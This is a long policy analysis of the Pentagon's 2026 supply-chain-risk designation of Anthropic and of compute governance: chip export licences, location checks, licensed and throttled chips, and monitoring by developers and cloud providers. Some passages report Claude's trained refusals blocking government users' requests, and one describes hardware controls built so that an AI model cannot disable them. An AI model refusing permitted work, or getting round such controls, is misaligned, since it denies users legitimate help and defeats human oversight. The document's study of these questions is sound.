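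On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security, while compelling it to supply Claude implies that it is essential.

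Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal decision followed on 3 March, supported by a four-page memorandum from Under Secretary Emil Michael dated 2 March. On 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

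Within about a week, before any review, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had blocked Claude or begun to remove it, and more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with the company.

### Two statutes and two results

Hegseth designated the company under two laws with similar purposes and different wording, and each led to a different court.

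| | Section 3252 (title 10, from 2010) | Section 4713 (title 41, from 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What the risk is | sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | sabotage, malicious functions, extraction of data or other manipulation of covered information technology |
| What the official must find | exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | the same |
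| Notice to the supplier beforehand | the statute does not require it | required, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result | Lin struck the designation down on 27 August | the court upheld the designation on 25 September, by 2 to 1 |

On 26 March, 27 days after the announcements, Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court. In August she ruled for Anthropic on three main grounds.

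The first issue was retaliation. The First Amendment forbids the government to punish a speaker for criticising it, and Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and rhetoric. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had risen. The department replied that it would have reached the same judgment if Anthropic had refused its terms without saying so publicly. Lin rejected this because the same restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. The department had also told her that it would fear tampering regardless of its contractual rights. She took this as a concession that the company would have faced the measures even if it had accepted the department's terms.

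On due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, she held that the government had to tell Anthropic its grounds and hear the company's answer before acting, since it had shown no emergency. A hearing would have mattered because undisputed evidence contradicted the main concern in the memorandum, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. According to that evidence, once a model runs on the department's systems, the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. Each new version is a separate model, which the department tests before using it. The government stopped defending the claim about mid-operation interference once the case was under way.

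Lastly, Lin found that the designation fell outside section 3252. She read the statute as aimed at hidden sabotage by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. She also found no sign that the department had considered milder measures, although the statute requires it to. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

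Her ruling left the department free to stop buying from Anthropic. She also ruled for the government on some points, including whether the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### Restrictions as a danger to the user

The other designation went to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April its judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case, in an order published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They weighed one company's financial loss against the prospect of judges managing military purchases during an armed conflict. Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that the department reviewed its decision and reaffirmed it on 3 June.

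The final ruling is the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority. His reasoning starts from Anthropic's own statement that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether the model would perform when needed. A tool that may refuse an order is a risk to its user, even if its maker has the best intentions.

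Section 4713 left room for this argument because it covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's later petition quotes the majority as reading "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, the law concerns what a supplier does to its product, not why, so the department did not have to show malice.

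The court also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to object, and had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, disagreeing with the majority about the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, according to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

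The different wording explains only part of the conflict between the two courts. The judges also disagreed about whether Hegseth's motive was to punish speech or to enforce a contract term. Lin had more to consider, because her case included the president's order and the ban on commercial dealings, whose breadth helped persuade her that officials wanted to make an example of the company. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing the narrower exclusion from the department's own supply chain.

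### Who held the switch?

Each side accused the other of having a power it could use against people who depended on it. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic wanted veto power over military operations. Anthropic complained that the government was using a security power to force a developer to remove limits that protect the public.

The accusation fits some of Anthropic's limits better than others. The bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons were contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not see whether the department complied. A breach could lead to a lawsuit, but a lawsuit would not stop a weapon in flight. Refusals that come from training are built into the model, so Anthropic cannot trigger one during a battle and the department cannot easily remove one. Lin's findings answer the fear of a remote switch, but they are a weaker answer to the D.C. Circuit's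 worry that a model may refuse at the wrong moment, a risk that only the department's own testing can reduce.

The incidents behind that worry look less serious in the California record. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the military episode, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, but the company did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the department that he had no objection. Michael's complaint about a December 2025 meeting was stronger. He said Anthropic's leaders told him there that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. If they meant it, an officer in a crisis would have had to reach the company by phone before going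 beyond that limit.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) makes the democratic argument for the government. He accepts Lin's view that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security". But he thinks a supplier that military systems depend on should not keep a private veto over lawful operations, because voters can remove a president but not a company's directors. Michael was still making the practical argument in November. In a television interview that Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, he said that the department's suppliers include weapons developers, and that a product they may not use for weapons is a supply chain risk.

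MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which seventeen former national security officials, who had served under presidents of both parties, took the opposite view. Hegseth announced the result four days before he signed the formal determination, which they called a hallmark of pretext. They also warned that developers will stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. That would be a loss to people outside the contract, such as Americans whose data a surveillance system might search.

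The same tests apply to the developer's limits. They exist to protect other people, so they are safety controls, and Anthropic is the holder. In his memorandum, Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for its own publicity, and a reputation for principle can be worth money to an AI company. But the limits did not leave the people they protect worse off, and Anthropic had little leverage because it kept offering to help the department leave.

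### What a purchasing power can show

Both designations rest on procurement law, which governs what the government buys, and not on AI safety law. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes section 4713 as rarely used. Each statute protects the government's own systems, so the government both holds the power and is the main party protected, and the designations do not clearly meet the first test. Soldiers and citizens depend on those systems, as a supporter of the department could point out, but by that reasoning nearly every government purchase would count as a safety control.

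The remaining tests depend on which court is right about motive. If Lin is right, the government gained a public example that could discourage other developers from criticising it, and it had no real security reason for such broad measures. Its later conduct fits her view fairly well. In April, senior White House officials talked with Anthropic about cooperating on its Mythos model, and according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency was starting to use it. If the D.C. Circuit is right, the department removed a supplier whose product might refuse an order, and the exclusion served the statute's purpose.

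The episode is therefore weak evidence about shutdown rights. It did not take Claude away from the general public, and it does not show whether the same officials would have suspended a model for everyone on a pretext. It is better evidence of how much a law's wording matters. In the view of two of the three judges, changing "an adversary" to "any person", followed by a loose verb, was enough to bring an open contract dispute within a law against sabotage. The drafters of a shutdown law such as the AI Kill Switch Act face the same choice of words.

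The designations also show how much the length of a review matters. On 9 March, Anthropic challenged both the ban on dealings with it and its exclusion under section 4713. The ban stood for 27 days before Lin suspended it, but the exclusion, which took effect in early March, was still in force in November. Anthropic says the Pentagon's blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

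The D.C. Circuit may reconsider the question. On 13 October Anthropic asked the same panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. It also objected that the judges had excused the lack of a prior hearing because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind, reasoning that would most help officials who decide in advance. On 18 November the government asked the full court to refuse, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Anthropic's request was still pending at that time. In the California case, the government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the appeal at both sides' request to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

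## Who controls access to AI chips, and what could they do with it?

The June order against Anthropic was an unusual use of export law. In AI, governments more often use export law to decide who can buy advanced chips. According to *The Closing Window*, a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 of these chips to train but only a few to run. A compute gate is therefore most effective before training, and much less effective once people have copies of the finished model.

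In late 2026, three parties controlled access to AI chips. The US government licensed exports, Nvidia chose its customers and set their terms, and the Chinese government decided which foreign chips could enter the country. Researchers have also proposed controls built into the chips themselves, which would keep working long after the chips were sold.

### Licences, registries and location checks

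An export licence is a one-time check, made before the chip leaves the country. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions: shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity sold to US customers for domestic use, Chinese buyers must follow screening procedures, and an independent tester must examine the chips in the United States. Congress is considering the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop companies selling Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

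Officials who judge applications one by one can favour a buyer, delay a seller or ask for something in return. They have much less control after delivery. Ansari notes that export controls depend on somebody being able to check where a chip went and who uses it, but provide no means of checking. Gomes recounts that by December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips under false shipping papers.

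A chip registry would record who owns each chip and where it is, starting at the factory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a worldwide one. Very few factories make advanced chips, so registering new ones would be fairly easy, while finding chips that companies have already sold would be much harder. A registry does not by itself stop anyone from getting or using chips, but its keeper would know how much computing power every company and country has, and therefore which of them a shortage would hurt most. The registry would have gaps, because smugglers do not register their chips and states may refuse to list those in military data centres.

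A location check works by timing. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

distance ≤ 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

A reply after 2 milliseconds means the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer without copying the chip's secret key to another device.

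Nvidia already has software of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports Nvidia's announcement on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install it. A program on the customer's server reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations of chips, the software also provides attestation, a signed report by the chip that others can check (*Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, TecnoAndroid, 2026). More than 100,000 chips already use Fleet Intelligence. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites an estimate that location checks of this kind are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough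 to tell Singapore from Shanghai.

The program only reads data, so Nvidia cannot use it to stop a chip. But Nvidia could refuse further sales to a customer who will not install it. The company has not disclosed what the penalty will be.

### A chip that needs permission to run

The most direct gate would be a chip that works only while it has a valid licence. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 proposal of this kind by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Designs differ, but a renewal would go roughly like this:

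1. The chip sends an authority a signed report of its identity, its software and the work it has done, along with a fresh random number.
2. The authority checks the report against its rules on owners, places and permitted workloads.
3. If the report passes, the authority uses its private signing key to sign a licence. The licence names the chip, repeats the random number and grants an allowance, such as a number of operations.
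4. The chip verifies the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer built into it. It also checks the random number, so nobody can use an old licence twice.
5. The chip counts down the allowance as it works. At zero it slows or stops until a new licence arrives.

Ansari describes a design by Petrie that would spread the checking and counting over some 10,000 small blocks. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up less than 1 per cent of an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but each one is physically exposed. A rival design, FlexHEG, puts a single supervising processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure.

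The penalty could be a slower chip rather than a complete shutdown. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted parts of its memory system. Making its main shared cache eight times slower to respond cut performance by 80 per cent while a language model was writing its answer, but had a negligible effect while it was reading the prompt. Shrinking the cache slowed prompt reading far more than answer writing. An authority could therefore greatly slow some kinds of AI work while leaving other programs on the chip largely unaffected.

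The larger a chip's allowance, the longer it can run after the authority refuses to renew its licence. A chip that performs r operations per second uses up an allowance of A operations in A ÷ r seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations per second, an allowance of 7.8 × 10²¹ lasts about 90 days. Suppose a company's chips have 90-day licences with renewal dates spread evenly over that period, and the authority stops renewing them. After 27 days, the time Judge Lin took to suspend the ban on dealings with Anthropic, 30 per cent of the chips would have stopped. If the licences lasted one day, all the chips would have stopped within a day.

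Long licences give the victim of a captured authority time to reach a court, but they are nearly useless in an emergency. If the same chips were running dangerous AI agents, about 99 per cent of the chips would still be working a day after the authority stopped renewing their licences.

### Where the power lies

| Point of control | What a holder could do with it | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|
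| Signing key | let a critic's licences run out | chips that slow or stop, with no order to challenge |
| Firmware update (a change to the chip's built-in software) | exempt a friend's chips from the check, or make a rival's chips report more than their owner agreed to | perhaps nothing |
| Definition of a permitted workload | set a limit just below the size of a rival's next training run | a published rule that applies to everyone |

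If AI chips need licences that expire, the holder of the signing key can do harm by not renewing them. A court can suspend an order to shut chips down, but when a licence is expiring it would have to compel the holder to sign a new one, and the chips might stop before it ruled. Several proposals would divide the key so that no single party could block a renewal.

Controlling the firmware may give greater power, because an update could rewrite the other steps. Designers can prevent this by putting the public key and the checking circuit in permanent memory. But then, if someone steals the signing key, nobody can replace the public key without replacing the chip.

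A workload rule gives a captured authority its best excuse for refusing access. Like the Texas truck limits, the rule can look neutral while targeting one party. The authority also has to judge what a chip is doing. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but only when users did not try to hide it. An authority with that error rate could refuse access out of hostility and plausibly call it a mistake.

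Slowing a chip may be easier to abuse than stopping it. Ma and Forzani keep their controls out of reach of all software, so that neither an AI model nor an intruder can switch them off. Because the owner's software can't reach the controls either, an owner whose chips ran 10 per cent slower than a competitor's might never find out why.

These dangers are still hypothetical. As of early December 2026, the gates stood as follows:

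| Gate | In use | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | US licences for advanced chips; Chinese approval of imports | an 18-month US ban on Blackwell sales to China |
| Registry | sellers' own records | a worldwide register of chips and owners |
| Location check | Nvidia's software, on more than 100,000 chips | a legal requirement for chips that leave the United States |
| Signed operating licence | some of the components, but no working system | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread widely |
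| Throttling inside the chip | simulations only | hardware that responds to a signed trigger |

### A share of the revenue

The closest thing to capture of a compute gate so far involves the export licence, the least direct of the gates.

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within the limits the Biden administration had set for China. The Trump administration restricted it anyway in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August it agreed to a 15 per cent revenue share with Nvidia and AMD. In December President Trump approved sales of the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, and the government's share rose to 25 per cent.

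Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* identifies two legal obstacles to such a share. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for export licence applications. For the H200, the government instead charges a 25 per cent import tariff. The tariff applies because the chips, which are made in Taiwan, must enter the United States for security testing before they go to China. A laboratory in Taiwan could presumably run the same test, but then the chips would not enter the United States and the tariff would not apply.

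Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, answered questions from members of Congress behind closed doors on 2 December 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Meeks Claims Trump Negotiated Nvidia Chip Sales to China Scandal* reports an account of his testimony from Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee and a political opponent of President Trump. Meeks said that Trump had personally negotiated the government's cut of the China sales with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and had first demanded 50 per cent. He also said that Teter had warned there was no legal way simply to hand over profits, and that the tariff was the workaround.

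Press accounts give no total for the tariff or for the earlier 15 per cent, so it is unclear how much money the government has collected. In July 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, and by 17 November it had stopped these shipments. If all those sales were of H200s and the tariff was charged on the selling price, it would come to $600 million. The sum could be lower, since Nvidia did not say how many of the chips were H200s. It could be higher, because around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, and some may already have incurred the tariff.

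### Was the gate for sale?

The administration defends its decision to relax the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, said in January that controls should change as technology changes, and that selling the H200 to China under conditions would strengthen the American technology industry. Huang had argued that shutting US chip makers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. The department also says its licence conditions "protected national security", according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026).

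China's conduct gives this defence some support. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing approves H200 imports case by case and wants its companies to buy Chinese processors. If Chinese buyers can increasingly get good chips at home, an American refusal to sell protects less than it used to.

Meeks replies that the administration "put our national security up for sale". The order of events is awkward for the government, which restricted the weaker H20 on security grounds and then, within eight months, approved the much stronger H200 in return for a larger share. Unlike the tariff, the conditions on buyers and testing concern the security risk. Officials could have asked for a location check on every chip in return for approval. According to Meeks, Teter did not know of any check that Nvidia had made on H200s after they reached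 China.

On the three tests, the government cited danger when it blocked chip sales to China, and it gained money when it allowed them. Whether the protected parties lost depends on how the chips are used in China, which is hard for outsiders to know. From December 2025 to May 2026, the administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, including some that the Pentagon lists as backed by the Chinese military. Most of these chips had not arrived by July, but in October a Chinese university with close ties to the armed forces bought H200s despite being on a US blacklist. This resembles corrosive capture because the government takes a quarter of each sale and so gains by allowing exports.

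Whether control over chips has been used for personal gain is also in dispute. Huang told members of Congress that Nvidia gave $25 million towards a new White House ballroom before it received approval for the H200, according to The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*. Meeks said the approval came about a month after the gift, but he offered no evidence that the gift was a condition of the licences.

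The two American holders also may not check each other much. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) reports that Huang resigned in November 2026 over an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and returned 11 days later. It also reports Trump's statement that the board would probably not have reinstated him without presidential pressure. A company whose chief executive owes his job partly to the president is in a weak position to refuse an official request to withhold chips from someone.

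### The H20 and the fear of a hidden switch

In July 2025, just after the United States had allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to resume, Chinese authorities summoned the company to answer allegations that the chip contained back doors, or hidden ways for an outsider to gain access. The suspicion had some basis, because members of the US Congress had introduced a bill two months earlier to track exported chips. But the Chinese authorities published no proof of a back door, and they had a commercial reason to make an American chip look unsafe.

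Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded in a public statement in August that the company's chips have no back doors or kill switches and should not have them. He argued that anything that lets one party disable a chip remotely gives hackers a single point to attack, and that such features would damage trust in American technology.

The dispute supports part of that last argument. Nobody has shown that the H20 contains a switch, but the possibility alone gave a large customer country a reason to distrust the chip. A visible switch with published rules might cause less suspicion than a rumoured one, but a foreign buyer would still have to trust whoever controlled it.

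### The Chip Security Act

The bill that preceded the dispute, the Chip Security Act, would require tracking. The Commerce Department would have to ensure that advanced chips sent abroad carry some mechanism for detecting whether anyone has diverted them to a prohibited country. Chip makers would also have to tell the government when they suspect diversion. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists the mechanisms that would qualify:

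- regular inspections or inventories at the customer's site;
- regular certificates from a US company that controls the chips;
- location checks by a trusted server;
- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce determines.

None of the three named methods would disable a chip. The fourth deserves the most attention because it leaves the choice to a single official. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's March 2026 text, which says the mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of diversion. Verification does not require a remote off switch, but a mechanism that both located and disabled a chip might satisfy the wording. A drafter worried about capture could exclude such a mechanism in one sentence.

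Rehman, who has no legal training, worries instead that the bill is too weak. Periodic inspections could be announced in advance, so a smuggler could move chips back before the inspectors arrive. The department would also have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government about $12 million up to 2031. Eastland reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December to include the bill in the annual defence act. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on the one that would include the bill.

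### Is a remote switch a hazard?

Nvidia earns more when it can sell chips widely, and tracking adds costs. Its public and private positions on tracking differed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff responded to the same requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has no written confirmation from them, but at the end of November Nvidia made a form of tracking compulsory for many of its own customers.

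This weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but it has little bearing on whether remote disabling is dangerous, because a chip can report its location without anyone being able to switch it off. Some people with no commercial interest partly agree with Nvidia about the danger. Ma and Forzani, who are at Princeton and want hardware controls on AI, also object that shutting down a whole chip creates a single point of failure and interrupts harmless work that shares the hardware.

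The severity of the hazard depends on the design. If chips stop when they receive a signed command, a thief who steals the signing key can stop every chip that obeys it, including those that a hospital or a power company relies on. Nvidia's objection to this design is very strong. If chips instead need licences that expire, the same thief could license chips that ought to stop, but could not cancel licences already in force. The danger to honest users is then an outage, because if an attacker takes the licensing authority offline, or a government orders it to stop signing, every chip eventually runs out of allowance and stops.

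Issuing longer licences or slowing chips instead of stopping them would make an outage less disruptive, but either would also weaken the control in an emergency. Nvidia's argument against an off switch is weaker if the chip accepts firmware updates, because whoever holds the key that approves those updates can probably disable the chip already. Refusing to add a switch therefore does not remove the need to trust the manufacturer.

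Doing without such controls also has drawbacks. *The Closing Window* considers what rival governments could do if they agreed to restrain AI but did not trust the monitoring of each other's chips. As a last resort, they might have to power down or disconnect the chips and let inspectors confirm it. That would stop permitted uses along with dangerous ones, and the economic loss would make governments less willing to agree to any restraint.

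## How could monitoring and access restrictions serve those who run them?

A limit on large training runs needs somebody who can tell when one is under way. A cloud provider can estimate the size of a run from the records it keeps for billing:

operations used = chips × seconds × operations per second × share of that speed achieved

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and reaches 40 per cent of that speed. The run uses about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. As Ansari notes, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with about a third as many operations poses systemic risk. The rental records also show what the run cost, which would be about $43 million at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. A regulator has good reason to want the operation count, but a competitor would also want the cost.

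Most monitoring of AI raises this problem, because data that reveal a danger are often worth something to the holder as well.

| Who monitors | What they can see | Use for safety | Other possible uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | prompts, answers, accounts | spotting a user who is planning an attack | copying a customer's product; identifying critics |
| Cloud provider | customers' identities, chip-hours, network traffic | spotting an undeclared training run | learning a rival's costs and plans |
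| Government with reporting rules | who trains large models, and where | checking that developers test dangerous models | helping favoured companies; putting pressure on critics |

### From prompts to power bills

A developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every prompt. It can use them to find users who are planning a computer attack, but also users who are drafting articles against the government. If another company builds a coding tool on the model, the prompts include the tool's own instructions along with the user's code. The developer could learn from them how the tool works and which features people use most, which is valuable if it also sells a coding tool, as OpenAI does with Codex.

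How much a developer can see of its model's use depends on where the model runs. When Claude ran on the US military's own systems, Anthropic could not read what users asked. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI supplies the same department only through the cloud, runs safeguards at its own discretion, and keeps cleared staff involved. OpenAI can therefore notice misuse more easily, but it also has more of the control that officials feared Anthropic having.

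Cloud providers see more of what companies are building than of what people write. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) studied how these providers could help enforce AI rules, drawing on interviews with providers and the privacy policies of six of them, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Providers already collect customers' names, payment details and internet addresses, the number and type of chips they rent, power consumption, and the traffic between machines. By design, they normally cannot inspect a customer's code or data, but they can still infer much about what the customer is doing. For example, tens of thousands of chips running at a steady rate, with little traffic to the outside internet, are probably training a large model.

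The study found that providers also use customer records to market new services and give outside vendors some information for promotion. Records useful to a regulator therefore already serve a commercial purpose. A law that made providers keep more of them would have to state whether sales staff could see them. The finding is not evidence that any provider has studied a rival's training runs, and telling a customer about a new storage plan harms nobody.

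A cloud provider may be more tempted to misuse its position when it also has an interest in AI models. Google trains its own models in its own data centres, while Microsoft has close financial ties to OpenAI, and Amazon to Anthropic. *Governing Through the Cloud* mainly warns that such partners could collude. Both profit from rapid progress, so they could agree to hide a training run they should report. The same ties could give a provider a reason to look into its partner's competitors. The paper suggests extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, and limits on how a platform's owner may compete with the businesses that use it.

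### What governments ask for

Governments mostly learn which AI models are being trained, and by whom, by asking developers. Ansari finds that the EU, the UK and the United States have all relied on self-reported figures from developers, and that none has set up an independent technical way to check them.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed using cloud providers as a second source of information. Its proposal, which Justia (2024) reproduces, would have made US providers verify the identity of foreign customers. The department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (KYC is "know your customer", the banks' term for identity checks) also has a section on reporting large training runs. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training reports.

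Training reports cover only the few companies that can afford to train a frontier model, and these companies can usually afford lawyers as well. The identity checks would have applied to all foreign customers, large or small. Critics objected that the checks would threaten privacy without doing much against computer crime. A government that wanted to know which foreign newspapers or campaign groups used American servers would learn almost nothing from the training reports, but it could learn a great deal from the identity checks.

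Officials may also be able to demand whatever a provider has collected. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services when told to. It also notes that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to between 42,000 and 43,996 accounts. Those figures measure the extent of legal access, not how many of the demands were improper.

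### The customer's customers

In November 2026 the United States began to require similar questions about data centres abroad. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips had apparently been able to rent them in other countries. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, announced a rule to stop companies getting around restrictions in this way, and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

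A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips abroad if it knows that a data centre will use them to rent out a large amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly equal to 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier counts as knowing if it is aware that such use is highly probable. Suppliers must therefore ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from those countries, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

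Enforcing the rule requires knowing who rents the chips. But the questions also show a chip seller who its customers' customers are, and the seller might want to supply some of them directly. The government also receives new information. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users, but anyone who relies on the exemption must report it to BIS, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

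Officials also gain considerable freedom to choose targets. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls. The agency now maintains that such rentals to China have been illegal since 2023, according to the National Law Review article. If that position holds, companies that relied on the old advice may face penalties, and officials can decide which of them to pursue. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, so BIS will have many applicants who need a quick decision. In early December the rule was only weeks old, so it was too soon to tell how officials would use this freedom.

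### Two coding tools and their suppliers

Developers can do more than watch their customers, because they can also refuse to serve them.

In June 2025 Anthropic cut direct access to two of its Claude models for Windsurf, an AI coding start-up. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the main reason was reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes him as saying "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said Anthropic was short of computing power. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, had already said his company wanted to pay for full capacity but was denied it, according to the news round-up *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*.

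Anthropic's refusal was an ordinary commercial decision, and Anthropic did not claim that Windsurf was dangerous, so the case fails the first test for capture. It is still good evidence of how easily a developer can exclude a customer. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) noted that nobody had confirmed OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf, which was still independent as far as the public knew. Windsurf quickly found other suppliers for the two older models but still had no access to the new Claude 4 models. Alternatives may therefore be scarcest for the newest models, which a coding tool most needs to keep up with its competitors.

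OpenAI's dispute over Cursor, another coding tool, is harder to classify because OpenAI gave reasons of both kinds. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the start-up behind Cursor in August 2026 (Shah and Kalia, 2026). On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, proposed 12 November as the last day, and said it would provide no future models in the meantime.

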